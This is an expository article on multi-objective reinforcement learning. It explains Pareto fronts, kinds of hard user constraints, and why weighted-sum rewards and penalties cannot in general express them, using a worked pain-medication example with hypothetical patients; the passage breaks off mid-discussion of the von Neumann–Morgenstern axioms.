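# Hard user constraints in multi-objective reinforcement learning: how to represent them and how to elicit them

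## Objectives, trade-offs and the two families of methods

Multi-objective reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns, by trial and error, to act well by several measures, which usually conflict. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) describes the operator of a dammed lake who must store water through winter and spring for farmers downstream, while people on the shore want the lake low enough not to flood. Researchers in the field build methods that find good compromises between such goals. But a user may also have a hard constraint, which is a requirement that no gain on other goals can justify breaking.

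In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent, such as a robot or a piece of software, acts in an environment step by step. At each step it observes the current state, picks an action and receives a reward, a number that is high when things go well. The environment then moves to a new state, often partly by chance. No one shows the agent the right action, so it has to learn from rewards and penalties alone (Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026, *TREX*). It learns a policy, which specifies an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. One run from start to finish is an episode, the sum of an episode's rewards is its return, and the expected return is the policy's value. Designers often shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ for each step of delay. This set-up is called a Markov decision process, after the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and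 action.

Many designers handle several goals by combining them into one reward. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) traces the most direct defence of this to Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which holds that maximising a single summed reward can capture everything people mean by goals. The hypothesis implies that even when people have several objectives, these can always be converted into a single number without loss.

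Hayes and colleagues object to the working practice that goes with this view. An engineer sets a large penalty for a flood and a positive reward for power, trains the agent, then adjusts the numbers and retrains until the behaviour seems tolerable. The engineer sees only the compromises those numbers produce and may miss far better ones. By choosing the numbers, the engineer also makes a decision that belongs to the government or the patient. A merged reward also makes the agent's decisions harder to explain. If a robot smashes a vase, the merged reward may show only that swerving scored 3.451 lower, whereas separate objectives could show that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of hitting the family dog by 0.5%, which is a reason people can dispute. Hayes and colleagues add that some preferences cannot be expressed as a sum of rewards at all, which is the most important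 objection for hard constraints.

### Value vectors and the Pareto front

A multi-objective Markov decision process keeps the states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factor of the ordinary kind and changes the reward. At each step the agent receives a list of *d* numbers, with *d* at least 2, one number for each objective. The value of a policy π is then a list as well, the value vector, whose *i*-th entry is the expected discounted total of the rewards for objective *i*:

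$$V_i(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\, r_{i,1} + \gamma\, r_{i,2} + \gamma^2\, r_{i,3} + \dots \big], \qquad i = 1, \dots, d$$

Here *r* with subscripts *i* and *t* is the reward on objective *i* after the agent's *t*-th action, and E is the average over all the ways an episode may start and unfold when the agent follows π.

For example, suppose an assistant program manages pain medication and can follow one of three policies, None, Mild or Strong. An episode is one day. The objectives are to maximize relief, measured in points, and minimize sedation, measured in hours, which enters the formula as a negative reward. Each policy gives the same result every day, so its value vector is also the patient's result on any given day, and for now a limit on the average is the same as a limit on every day. The assistant has two patients, Anna, who refuses any day with more than 6 hours of sedation, and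 Ben, who has no limit.

| Policy | Relief (points) | Sedation (hours) | Anna, at most 6 hours | Ben, no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | acceptable | acceptable |
| Mild | 4 | 5 | acceptable | acceptable |
| Strong | 10 | 10 | refused | acceptable |

With one objective, any two policies can be ranked or tied by value, but this isn't always possible with value vectors, since one policy may be better on relief and worse on sedation. Pareto dominance is a weaker comparison, in which one policy dominates another when it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. A policy that no available policy dominates is Pareto-optimal, and the value vectors of all such policies form the Pareto front.

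All three treatments pass this test. Mild gives 4 points more relief than None but causes 5 more hours of sedation. Strong gives 6 points more relief than Mild but causes another 5 hours of sedation. In each pair, the treatment with more relief also causes more sedation, so neither dominates the other, and the front consists of (0, 0), (4, 5) and (10, 10).

This holds only if the assistant may not mix policies. If it tossed a fair coin each morning to choose between None and Strong, the expected result would be 5 points of relief and 5 hours of sedation. Mild gives only 4 points for the same 5 hours, so it would drop off the front. In a standard single-objective problem, as Roijers and colleagues recall, some deterministic policy is always optimal, so a designer loses nothing by ignoring mixtures. With several objectives, a randomised policy can be strictly better than every deterministic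 one. A designer might still choose not to allow randomising. Hayes and colleagues give the example of medicine, where patients would probably object to a random choice of drug. Anna certainly would, since the coin would give her 10 hours of sedation on half of her days. In what follows, the assistant chooses one of the three treatments and keeps to it.

### What Pareto optimality leaves open

Choosing from the front requires preferences. The usual way to represent them is a utility function *u*, which turns a value vector into one number for how much a user likes it. The simplest utility function is the weighted sum, which multiplies each objective by a fixed weight and adds the results. Suppose Ben counts an hour of sedation as the loss of half a point of relief. None then scores 0, Mild scores 4 − 2.5 = 1.5 and Strong scores 10 − 5 = 5, so he chooses Strong.

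Anna's utility function has a different shape. One version of it equals the relief if sedation lasts 6 hours or less, and −1 if it lasts longer. None scores 0, Mild scores 4 and Strong scores −1, so Mild is her best treatment. Strong ranks below None, which does nothing for her pain, and would still score −1 if it gave a thousand points of relief. Roijers and colleagues likewise say that, under constrained objectives, a policy that fails a constraint ranks below every policy that meets all of them, however well it performs on the remaining objectives. Roy (2024), in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, makes a similar point about a robot that has to reach a target without damaging its surroundings. Both requirements are "nonnegotiable criteria", and the robot should not be free to trade one for the other.

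Strong is Pareto-optimal even though Anna ranks it last. Hayes and colleagues start from the undominated set, which contains every policy that is best under at least one possible utility function. If we know only that utility rises when an objective improves, this set is the Pareto front. A policy is therefore on the front if some conceivable user would want it most. Ben is such a user for Strong, so Anna's refusal, however firm, does not remove it.

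Pareto optimality therefore rules out wasteful options, such as a treatment that gives 4 points of relief for 7 hours of sedation when Mild gives the same relief for 5. It does not guarantee that a particular user would accept the compromise. A designer who presents the front to Anna as a list of good options includes one that she considers worse than no treatment.

For Anna, it is enough to compute the front and remove the policies she refuses, because sedation is itself one of the objectives. Any policy that dominated Mild would have at most 5 hours of sedation, so she would accept it too. Removing Strong therefore cannot leave her without a policy she would have preferred.

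This remedy does not always work, though. In *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) study problems in which the limits apply to costs that are separate from the objectives. They call a policy safe Pareto-optimal if it respects the limits and no other policy that respects them dominates it. Deleting the unsafe policies from the ordinary front does not in general yield these policies, because an unsafe policy may dominate a safe one and so keep it off the front. If the designers had scored the treatments on relief alone, Strong would have dominated the other two and been the only one on the front. Deleting it would then have left Anna with no options, although Mild is available and would suit her well. So a designer should either include among the objectives any quantity that a user may want to limit, or impose the limit before searching for the best policies.

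### Known preferences and unknown ones

Hayes and colleagues recommend a utility-based approach. The designer first collects whatever information is available about the user's utility function and decides which kinds of policy to permit, and then decides what sort of solution to compute. An older, axiomatic approach takes the Pareto front as the answer from the start. They object to it mainly because of the computation it requires. The front is often very large, and an agent may spend much of its training on compromises of very low utility to anyone who will use the system. For instance, if every patient of the treatment assistant had a limit of 6 hours, training spent on perfecting Strong would be wasted.

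The choice of method depends mainly on whether the utility function is available before training. If it is, and it will not change, one policy is enough. The designer trains the assistant on Anna's utility function and gets Mild, or on Ben's and gets Strong. These are called single-policy methods. A common approach extends Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the expected return of each action in each state. The agent stores a vector of estimates for each action instead of one number, and applies the utility function to these vectors to decide which action looks best.

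A limit counts as a known preference here. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (Ding, Vamplew and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a traveller planning a trip. If the traveller cannot say how to weigh time against money, the algorithm has to learn every policy that no other policy dominates. If the traveller has a set budget, the algorithm needs to learn only one policy. In constrained reinforcement learning, the agent maximises one reward and keeps the others within stated thresholds. Roy likewise classes this as a single-policy approach.

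The utility function is often unknown at training time. Roijers and colleagues imagine a city that wants a transport system with short journeys and little pollution, and that must buy pollution credits at a price that changes daily. Replanning the whole system every day may be infeasible. The planner can instead compute in advance a set of policies that contains a best one for every possible price, then select the right policy once the day's price is known. In a harder variant, a new train line would spoil a beautiful view and the decision-makers cannot put a figure on the loss, so they compare the computed alternatives and choose one. Both cases call for a multi-policy method, which trains a set of policies or a single adjustable policy.

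Hayes and colleagues add two more cases that need many policies. Preferences may change after training, as when a new government inherits its predecessor's plans for military purchases, or a user may want to review and revise a choice before it takes effect. They also describe an interactive case, in which the agent questions the user during training to narrow down the utility function. This process can end in a single policy, even though the preferences were unknown at the start.

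Some multi-policy methods run a single-policy method repeatedly with different settings of the utility function. Others keep several value vectors within one training run. *Pareto Conditioned Networks* (2022) instead trains one neural network that takes the desired compromise as an input and produces a policy to match. The paper's motivating example is radiotherapy, where the right balance between destroying a tumour and sparing the healthy tissue around it may differ from case to case and is hard to identify without seeing the options. The paper also notes that multi-policy methods are attractive because the Pareto front does not depend on the decision maker's preferences, so it stays fixed once the agent has learned it. Roy cautions that multi-policy methods need more computation.

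Because the set does not depend on the user, the assistant can learn None, Mild and Strong before it meets any patients and use the same set for Anna and Ben. But the set does not take Anna's hard constraint into account, so the constraint has to be applied later, when someone selects a policy for her. That works only if the set contains a policy she accepts, and a method that searches by weighted sums may miss Mild. A single-policy method has no selection stage, so the training problem must include Anna's constraint from the start. Otherwise, the assistant could settle on Strong.

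Li and colleagues offer one algorithm for a preference fixed in advance and another that explores first and accepts any preference later, which is the same division into two families. In both, the thresholds are given as part of the problem, and only the weighting of the objectives is open. An assistant that does not yet know whether it will treat Anna or Ben faces a different unknown, because it lacks the threshold itself.

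Anna's case raises two questions. The first, about representation, is whether a single-policy or multi-policy method can encode her refusal so that no amount of relief outweighs it. The second, about elicitation, is how the assistant can learn her limit, and what happens to her if it learns the wrong one. Roijers and colleagues remark that people find it much easier to choose among actual alternatives than to weigh hypothetical trade-offs. Anna may well turn down Strong on sight without being able to say that her limit is 6 hours rather than 7 or 9.

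## What a hard constraint limits, and how strictly

Hard constraints differ in what they limit and in how strictly they apply. Anna's constraint sets a maximum level of sedation for every day. Another patient might limit the hours of sedation they accept for a given amount of relief, or might apply a limit only to the daily average. A designer has to decide both before training, because each version has its own formula and allows different treatments.

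### Levels, exchange rates and combinations

Let *r* be a treatment's relief in points and *s* its sedation in hours. Anna's constraint is a limit on a level:

$$s \le 6$$

Clara, another patient, limits an exchange rate. She will accept at most *x* extra hours of sedation for each extra point of relief, compared with a reference treatment that has relief *r*₀ and sedation *s*₀:

$$s - s_0 \le x\,(r - r_0)$$

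With None as the reference and *x* = 1, this becomes *s* ≤ *r*. David refuses a combination. He can put up with heavy sedation or with pain, but not with both, so he rules out any treatment that has more than 4 hours of sedation and less than 6 points of relief:

$$s \le 4 \quad \text{or} \quad r \ge 6$$

The diagram shows the three acceptable regions, with relief increasing to the right and sedation increasing upwards. A hash marks a result the patient accepts, and a dot marks one the patient refuses.

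```
hours   Anna            Clara           David
 10     . . . . . .     . . . . . #     . . . # # #
  8     . . . . . .     . . . . # #     . . . # # #
  6     # # # # # #     . . . # # #     . . . # # #
  4     # # # # # #     . . # # # #     # # # # # #
  2     # # # # # #     . # # # # #     # # # # # #
  0     # # # # # #     # # # # # #     # # # # # #
points  0 2 4 6 8 10    0 2 4 6 8 10    0 2 4 6 8 10
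```

Anna's region is a box that is open on some sides. If she also required a minimum amount of relief, the box would gain another side parallel to an axis. Clara's region is a cone with its tip at the reference treatment, so any change she accepts stays acceptable when scaled up. She would accept 20 hours of sedation for 20 points of relief, because her constraint limits the hours of sedation per point of relief but not the total hours.

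Clara's verdicts also depend on the reference. Compared with None, she gives up 5 hours for 4 points with Mild, so she refuses it, while with Strong she gives up 10 hours for 10 points, which just passes. If she already takes Mild and compares the treatments with that, all three pass, including Mild itself. A designer therefore needs to record both her rate and the reference to capture her constraint.

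In multi-objective optimisation, researchers use cones to compare options. One option dominates another if the difference between them lies in the cone. The usual choice, according to *Representing the Non-dominated Set of Multi-objective Optimization Problems with Polyhedral Ordering Cones* (2026), is the Pareto cone, which contains only changes that make no objective worse. Wider cones also permit some trades. *Vector Optimization with Gaussian Process Bandits* (2024) describes a user who will give up some of one objective for a sufficient gain in another. *A Branch and Bound Algorithm for Multiobjective Optimization Problems* (2024) links one family of cones to solutions whose rates of exchange stay between a chosen number ε and 1/ε. A cone fits Clara's case only if her rate of exchange is constant. If her tenth hour of sedation bothered her more than her first, the edge of her region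 would curve, and the region would no longer be a cone.

Anna's and Clara's regions are convex, meaning that a straight line between any two acceptable points stays inside the region. David's region isn't convex, because he accepts None and Strong, but the midpoint between them, 5 points of relief for 5 hours of sedation, is in the corner he rules out. Some methods therefore can't handle his constraint. *Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints* (2019), for example, gives a method for finding a policy whose expected measurements fall inside a convex target set, which could be a box or a cone but not David's L-shape.

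Only Anna's constraint applies no matter how much relief a treatment gives. At 10 hours of sedation, 6 points of relief are enough for David and 10 for Clara, but no amount is enough for Anna. Anna therefore accepts None and Mild, while Clara and David accept None and Strong. An assistant that mistook Anna for Clara or David would withhold Mild, her best treatment, and give her Strong, which she refuses.

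### Average, chance, per-episode and per-step constraints

So far each treatment has had the same result every day. If the assistant may switch treatments from day to day, or if a treatment's effects vary, a day's sedation is a random quantity, and a limit of 6 hours can mean several things. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven formulations, which differ mostly in which of four kinds of constraint they use. In the table, *c*ₜ is the sedation in step *t* of the day, and *C* is the day's total. The formulas leave out discounting, which makes little sense within a day.

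| Constraint | Formula | Meaning for Anna |
|---|---|---|
| Average | $\mathbb{E}[C] \le 6$ | Sedation averages at most 6 hours a day |
| Chance | $\mathbb{P}(C \le 6) \ge 1-\delta$ | With δ = 0.05, each day has at least a 95% chance of staying within 6 hours |
| Per-episode | $\mathbb{P}(C \le 6) = 1$ | Every day stays within 6 hours |
| Per-step | $\mathbb{P}(c_t \le b) = 1$ for every *t* | No part of the day has more than *b* hours |

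Suppose the assistant picks at random each morning, giving Strong on 60% of days and None on the rest. Mean sedation is 0.6 × 10 = 6 hours and mean relief is 0.6 × 10 = 6 points. This policy meets the average limit but breaks Anna's daily limit on 60% of days.

It is also what an agent should learn if its task is to maximise mean relief under the average limit. Mild alone gives 4 points, and the best mixture of Mild and Strong within the limit, with Strong on 20% of days, gives 5.2. *Safe Posterior Sampling for Constrained MDPs with Bounded Constraint Violation* (2023) notes that there may be no optimal deterministic policy under an average constraint. *Uncertainty Quantification and Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains that the optimal policy is usually deterministic except in one state, where it randomises between two actions in the proportion that exactly uses up the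 limit. For the treatment assistant, that proportion is 60%.

Even without the coin toss, a policy can meet a limit on average and break it on some days, because the environment can be random too. If Mild caused 3 hours of sedation on half of all days and 7 hours on the others, its mean would be 5 hours, but it would break Anna's limit on the 7-hour days. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2024) rules out randomised policies but still treats average constraints and constraints that hold with probability one as separate cases.

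The per-episode constraint is the strictest of the constraints on a day's total. If every day stays within 6 hours, so does the average, and the chance constraint holds for any δ. The average and chance constraints are weaker, and neither implies the other. The 60% mixture meets the average constraint but fails the chance constraint unless δ is at least 0.6. Conversely, a treatment that causes exactly 6 hours of sedation on 95% of days and 10 hours on the rest meets a chance constraint with δ = 0.05 but averages 6.2 hours.

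If Anna accepts every day's result, she also accepts the average, because her region is convex and so contains the average of any points in it. This can fail for David. If a fair coin toss chooses between None and Strong each day, he accepts every day's result but refuses the average, which is 5 points and 5 hours. A constraint on the average would therefore rule out this policy, even though it never gives him a bad day.

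A tight enough average constraint implies a chance constraint. Wachi and colleagues consider an agent that must avoid certain unsafe states. The probability of entering one at least once in an episode cannot exceed the expected number of steps spent in them, so capping that expected number at 0.05 also keeps the probability at or below 5%. This is safe but can exclude good policies. An agent that enters an unsafe state in 4% of episodes and stays for ten steps each time meets the 5% limit, but it fails the cap because its expected number of unsafe steps is 0.4.

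Per-step limits guarantee the daily limit only if they add up to 6 hours or less. Allowing 2 hours in each third of the day would guarantee it, but would also forbid a day on which all 5 hours of Mild's sedation fell in one night, to which Anna has no objection. Wachi and colleagues show that per-step limits can match the daily limit exactly if the limit at each step is what remains of the day's allowance. After 4 hours of sedation in the morning, for example, the limit is 2 hours. However, a designer cannot write these limits down in advance, because they depend on how much sedation has already occurred that day. In the corresponding result for average constraints, the limits depend on the policy itself.

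*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) compares the average and per-episode versions in a small problem. At each step the agent can go left, which earns one unit of reward and causes one unit of damage, or go right, which ends the episode. If no episode may have more than 5 units of damage, the best policy goes left five times and then right. If only the average must stay within 5, a policy that goes left with probability 5/6 at every step is optimal, and it also earns 5 units of reward on average. With that probability, about a third of episodes cause more than 5 units of damage. The looser constraint brings no extra reward here, but it allows a simpler policy, because an agent that must stop after five moves to the left has to keep count of the damage.

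Wachi and colleagues note that constraints which must hold with probability one usually lower the reward. For Anna, mean relief falls from 6 points to 4. Average constraints are also easier to compute with. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (Lu and Yi, 2026) explains that a designer who knows the transition probabilities can solve a problem with average constraints as a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem. A chance constraint depends on the whole distribution of outcomes, and the set of policies that satisfy it is generally not convex. Average constraints are popular partly for these reasons, which have no bearing on what a user means by a limit.

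An average constraint can express a stricter one if the designer changes what the agent averages. Ding and colleagues study a spaceship that must complete a round trip as fast as possible with a success rate of at least 88%. Each trip scores 1 for success and 0 for failure, so the average score is the probability of success, and the 88% minimum is a chance constraint. The best policy succeeds 90% of the time and takes 14.5 units of time on average, while the policy that never fails takes 22. For Anna, the designer can add an objective that scores 1 on any day with more than 6 hours of sedation and 0 on other days, and require its average to be zero. Mild meets this constraint, but the 60% mixture does not because it averages 0.6.

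### Utility of the average and average utility

The same choice arises for utility functions. Let **R** be the vector of returns from one episode, which for the assistant means one day's relief and sedation. A designer can average the returns first and then apply the utility function, or apply it to each episode and average the results:

$$u\big(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{R}]\big) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[u(\mathbf{R})\big]$$

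Researchers call the utility of the expected return "scalarised expected returns" (SER) and the expected utility of the return "expected scalarised returns" (ESR). The two are equal for a weighted sum, but they rank the policies differently for Anna's utility function (the relief, or −1 for a breach).

| Policy | Utility of the expected return | Expected utility of the return |
|---|---|---|
| None every day | 0 | 0 |
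| Mild every day | 4 | 4 |
| Strong on 60% of days, None on the rest | 6 | 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × 0 = −0.6 |

The mixture ranks first when the assistant averages before applying the utility function and last when it averages afterwards. Peng, Tian and Fain (2025), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, point out that the gap between the two measures can be as wide as possible. Suppose the utility function multiplies two objectives, and in each episode a policy does well on one and scores zero on the other. The policy may be optimal by the utility of its expected return and still have an expected utility of zero.

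Hayes and colleagues illustrate the choice with a commuter. If the employer is flexible, early arrivals make up for late ones, and the commuter should maximise the utility of the expected return. If the employer fines every late arrival, each journey matters separately, and the commuter should maximise the expected utility of the return. They put medical treatment in the second category because each patient lives with the outcome of their own treatment. They also report that most work in the field uses the first criterion and that the second has received far less study.

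Expected utility is closer to Anna's refusal, but does not guarantee it. A new drug might always give 10 points of relief, with 5 hours of sedation on 90% of days and 10 hours on the rest. Its expected utility is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 1 = 8.9, more than twice that of Mild, even though it breaks her limit one day in ten. Scoring a breach at −1 was enough when each treatment had a fixed result, because any policy that broke the limit then scored −1 overall. When results vary, the designer needs a separate constraint or an infinite penalty. Castellano and colleagues use an infinite penalty, adding minus infinity to the value of any policy that has some chance of exceeding the limit.

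### Which reading fits a refusal

Anna's limit applies to every day, so hers is a per-episode constraint. An average limit would suit someone for whom a light day makes up for a heavy one. Such cases are rarer than they seem, because people who think in totals usually have a definite period in mind. Suppose a patient refuses more than 42 hours of sedation a week. The 60% mixture averages exactly 42 hours, but any week with five or more days of Strong exceeds the limit, which happens about two weeks in five. The designer should lengthen the episode to a week and keep the constraint per-episode.

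The length of the episode also determines how the breaches are distributed among patients. In *Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming* (2024), a controller with a mixed policy draws one policy before the episode starts and follows it to the end. If an episode were a patient's whole course of treatment, the 60% mixture would give six patients in ten Strong every day and the other four no treatment. Average sedation would still be 6 hours, but no patient would be close to that average.

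Per-step constraints fit cases where the user refuses to accept something at any moment, such as being drowsy at the wheel. Wachi and colleagues mention speed limits, which apply at every instant and change along the road.

When outcomes are uncertain, a per-episode constraint may be too strict. If every drug has a tiny chance of causing a very long sleep, requiring the limit to hold with probability one rules out all of them. The nearest workable version is a chance constraint, but the user then also has to accept δ, the allowed probability of a breach. A small δ can mislead, since a 1% chance per day amounts to three or four breaches a year on average. A chance constraint also doesn't limit the size of a breach, so 7 hours and 20 hours count the same. For disasters, even a small probability may be too much. Hayes and colleagues argue that a dam operator should not consider a policy with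 any chance of opening the gates and draining the reservoir onto a town, however good its other outcomes.

Constraints also differ in when they start to apply. Wachi and colleagues distinguish algorithms that aim for safety only after training from those that also try to guarantee it during training. If the assistant learns by treating Anna, her refusal also applies while it is still learning.

### When no policy satisfies the constraint

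A user's constraints may be infeasible, meaning that no option satisfies them all. Suppose Anna also insists on at least 5 points of relief every day. The treatments None and Mild give too little relief, and Strong causes too much sedation, so no treatment satisfies all her constraints.

Utility functions of the kind used above can't rank policies when every available policy breaks the limit. All of them score −1, or minus infinity, so a day with 6.1 hours of sedation ties with a day of 20 hours. The designer needs another rule, such as a lexicographic order that determines which requirement to relax first, and only Anna can say what that rule should be.

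Theoretical work often assumes that the constraint can be satisfied. *Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming*, for instance, assumes that some policy satisfies it with room to spare. More usefully, Castellano and colleagues show how to compute, for each state and action, the smallest damage budget with which an agent can be certain of staying within its limit. If this minimum exceeds the available budget for every action in the starting state, the constraint is infeasible, and the smallest of these minimums is the lowest limit the agent could respect. The calculation also identifies states in which an agent that began safely has no safe action left. In Anna's case, the lowest workable limit is 10 hours, because only Strong gives her 5 points of relief.

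An algorithm may also fail to find an acceptable policy when one exists. Lu and Yi's method, which learns from samples, accepts a policy only if it can certify that the probability of a breach is low enough, with a margin for error. If no policy passes, the method returns "unresolved", which does not prove that the constraint is infeasible. There may be too little data, or a good policy may often stay only just within the limit, where the method's cautious rounding counts the outcome as a breach.

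Constraining averages can make infeasible demands feasible without giving the user a single acceptable day. The 60% mixture meets both of Anna's demands on average, with a mean relief of 6 points and a mean sedation of 6 hours. But each day brings either 10 hours of sedation or no relief, and she would accept neither.

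## Why weighted sums cannot in general express a hard constraint

A designer who wants an agent to avoid sedation will usually start by picking a weight *w* and training the agent to maximise relief minus *w* times hours of sedation. With a small weight, the agent accepts more drowsiness to get more relief, and with a large one it gives up relief to reduce drowsiness. No weight produces Mild, the treatment that suits Anna's limit of 6 hours.

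### A weight is an exchange rate

With weight *w*, None scores 0, Mild scores 4 − 5*w* and Strong scores 10 − 10*w*.

| Weight | None | Mild | Strong | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 5 | Strong |
| 0.9 | 0 | −0.5 | 1 | Strong |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | None and Strong tie |
| 1.1 | 0 | −1.5 | −1 | None |
| 1.5 | 0 | −3.5 | −5 | None |

Mild beats None only when *w* is below 0.8, and it beats Strong only when *w* is above 1.2. No weight is both.

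No weighted sum of relief and sedation selects Mild, because Mild lies below the straight line from None to Strong on a plot of relief against sedation. At 5 hours of sedation, that line is at 5 points of relief, and Mild gives only 4. For any given weights, points with the same score also lie on a straight line. The best treatment is the last point this line touches as it slides towards more relief and less sedation. That point is always on the outer edge of the set, and Mild lies inside the edge.

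Even when a weight selects Mild, it does not represent Anna's limit. If Mild gave 6 points of relief, it would lie above the line, and any weight between 0.8 and 1.2 would select it. At *w* = 1, this better Mild scores 1 and the other two score 0. But if a new version of Strong gives 12 points of relief for the same 10 hours, it scores 2, and the assistant switches to a treatment that Anna refuses. Raising the weight does not solve this, because for any weight, enough relief will outweigh 10 hours. A larger weight also penalizes hours that Anna does not mind. At *w* = 1.3, the better Mild scores −0.5, so the assistant leaves her pain untreated.

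A weight sets how much relief makes up for an hour of sedation, and Clara's constraint does the same. At *w* = 1, the treatments that score at least 0 are exactly those that satisfy her constraint, *s* ≤ *r*.

### The best weight for an average limit

Weights can more plausibly express limits on averages. In a constrained Markov decision process, the standard model for such limits, optimisation theory assigns each limit a penalty rate, called a Lagrange multiplier. With the right multipliers, the best policy within the limits is also one of the policies with the highest combined score. So it seems that a designer who knew the multipliers could use them as weights and drop the constraints.

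*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020) illustrates the problem with an example that has two states, left and right. On the left the agent can stay or move right, and on the right it can only stay. Each action earns a main reward and a constrained reward. Staying on the left earns 0 on both, staying on the right earns 1 on both, and moving from left to right earns 1 on the main reward and −1 on the constrained one. The discount factor is zero, so only the first step counts. The expected constrained reward must be at least 0.

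Let β be the probability of starting on the left and *p* the probability that the agent stays there. The two expected rewards are

$$V_{\text{main}} = \beta(1-p) + (1-\beta), \qquad V_{\text{constrained}} = -\beta(1-p) + (1-\beta)$$

The constraint therefore requires *p* ≥ (2β − 1)/β. The main reward falls as *p* rises, so when β is above 0.5 the best choice is the smallest value allowed, *p*\* = (2β − 1)/β. If β is 0.8, the agent should stay with probability 0.75, which earns 0.4 on the main reward. The only deterministic policy that satisfies the constraint always stays, which earns 0.2.

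The best probability also depends on β. It is 0.75 when β is 0.8 and 1/3 when β is 0.6. An ordinary Markov decision process always has a deterministic policy that is best from every starting state. Here, an agent that starts on the left has to know how likely a start on the right was, because starts on the right leave slack in the constraint that it uses.

Adding *w* times the constrained reward to the main one gives moving from the left a score of 1 − *w* and staying a score of 0. If *w* is below 1, the agent always moves, which breaks the constraint. If *w* is above 1, it always stays and loses half of the reward it could have had. The optimal multiplier is exactly 1, where moving and staying tie, so every value of *p* gives the same total. With β at 0.8, that total is 0.4. The best policy achieves it, but so does always moving, whose constrained reward is −0.6, so an algorithm that maximises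 the combined reward could return either.

Szepesvári compares this to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob plays each move a third of the time, Alice wins nothing on average whatever she plays. She should still randomise, because if she always played rock, Bob could switch to paper and beat her. The multiplier, which sets the constraint's weight in the sum, corresponds to Bob's strategy. The best constrained policy has to remain best when the multiplier can change, and maximising a sum with a fixed weight doesn't test for this.

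The same happens in the treatment example. With an average limit of 6 hours, the optimal multiplier is 1, the weight at which None and Strong tie. Every mixture of the two also ties, including mixtures that exceed the limit because they give Strong on more than 60% of days.

*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) points out that any single reward maximised in expectation has a deterministic optimal policy. So when only a random policy is optimal under a constraint, no fixed reward can have that policy as its only optimum.

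### Rewards that change during training

The reward need not stay fixed, however. In *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021) study goals that are convex functions of how often the agent takes each action in each state. They prove that for some of these goals no fixed reward has the same optimal policies. They treat the problem as a game between two algorithms. One sets the reward and changes it after each round in response to what the agent did, and the other, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, learns to maximise it. With suitable algorithms, the average of the policies over *K* rounds approaches the optimum, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√*K*. They also extend the method to convex constraints on how often the agent takes each action in each state.

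In the treatment example, the designer could raise *w* by 0.01 for every hour above 6 and lower it by 0.01 for every hour below. While *w* is under 1, the assistant chooses Strong, which raises *w* by 0.04 each round. Once *w* passes 1, the assistant chooses None, which lowers *w* by 0.06 each round. The weight stays near 1, so the assistant must choose Strong in six rounds for every four of None. Averaged over rounds, this is the mixture with 60% Strong, which is the best policy under the average limit.

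That resolves the objection for average limits, but only the average over rounds converges. In any single round the assistant's policy is None or Strong, so a designer who keeps only the last round's policy may get 10 hours of sedation every day. The method also doesn't help Anna, because each round uses a weighted sum and so never produces Mild. Lagrangian training, a common way to train one policy under constraints, adjusts its weights on the same principle.

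### Penalties for breaking the limit

A designer can do better for Anna by subtracting *w* points on any day with more than 6 hours of sedation, instead of penalising every hour. The treatments None, Mild and Strong then score 0, 4 and 10 − *w*, so Mild is best whenever *w* is above 6. The score is still a weighted sum, but one of its objectives is now whether the limit is breached.

*Safe Value Functions* (2021) shows that, under a technical assumption, there is a finite penalty above which every optimal policy is safe and also solves the constrained problem. The argument relies on a bound on how long an agent can delay a failure that has become unavoidable. The bound matters because discounting shrinks later penalties, so the penalty would have little effect on an agent that could delay the failure indefinitely.

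How large the penalty must be depends on which policies are being compared. The new drug always gives 10 points of relief but causes 10 hours of sedation on one day in ten. Its average score is 10 − 0.1*w*, so the penalty *w* must exceed 60 for Mild to score higher. If the drug broke the limit on only one day in a thousand, the penalty would have to exceed 6,000. In general, the penalty must exceed the extra reward a policy gains by breaking the limit, divided by its probability of doing so. With finitely many policies, any penalty above the largest of these ratios is enough. But if the same gain is available at ever smaller risks, then for any finite penalty, some policy that breaks the limit will still score higher than those that respect it.

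Large penalties also make learning harder. With a penalty of 6,000 and a breach on one day in a thousand, the daily score has a standard deviation of about 190 points. The agent would need about 36,000 days of data to reduce the standard error of its average to one point, and None and Mild differ by only 4 points. The penalty has no effect until the agent has seen a breach, and after 1,000 days on the drug there is still a 37% chance that none has occurred. In that case, the drug looks better than Mild however large the penalty is. The right penalty also depends on gains and risks that the agent is supposed to discover by training, so the designer may not know how to set it.

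### Infinitely bad outcomes

If every finite penalty can fail, the designer might treat a breach as infinitely bad. This conflicts with one of the assumptions behind ordinary utility functions. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out four axioms for preferences between lotteries, meaning options whose outcomes depend on chance. Preferences are complete if the person can rank any two lotteries or call them equal, and transitive if the rankings never run in a circle. Independence requires that mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, leaves their order unchanged. The remaining axiom is continuity:

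$$p \succsim q \succsim r \;\Rightarrow\; \alpha p + (1-\alpha)r \approx q \ \text{ for some } \alpha \in [0,1]$$

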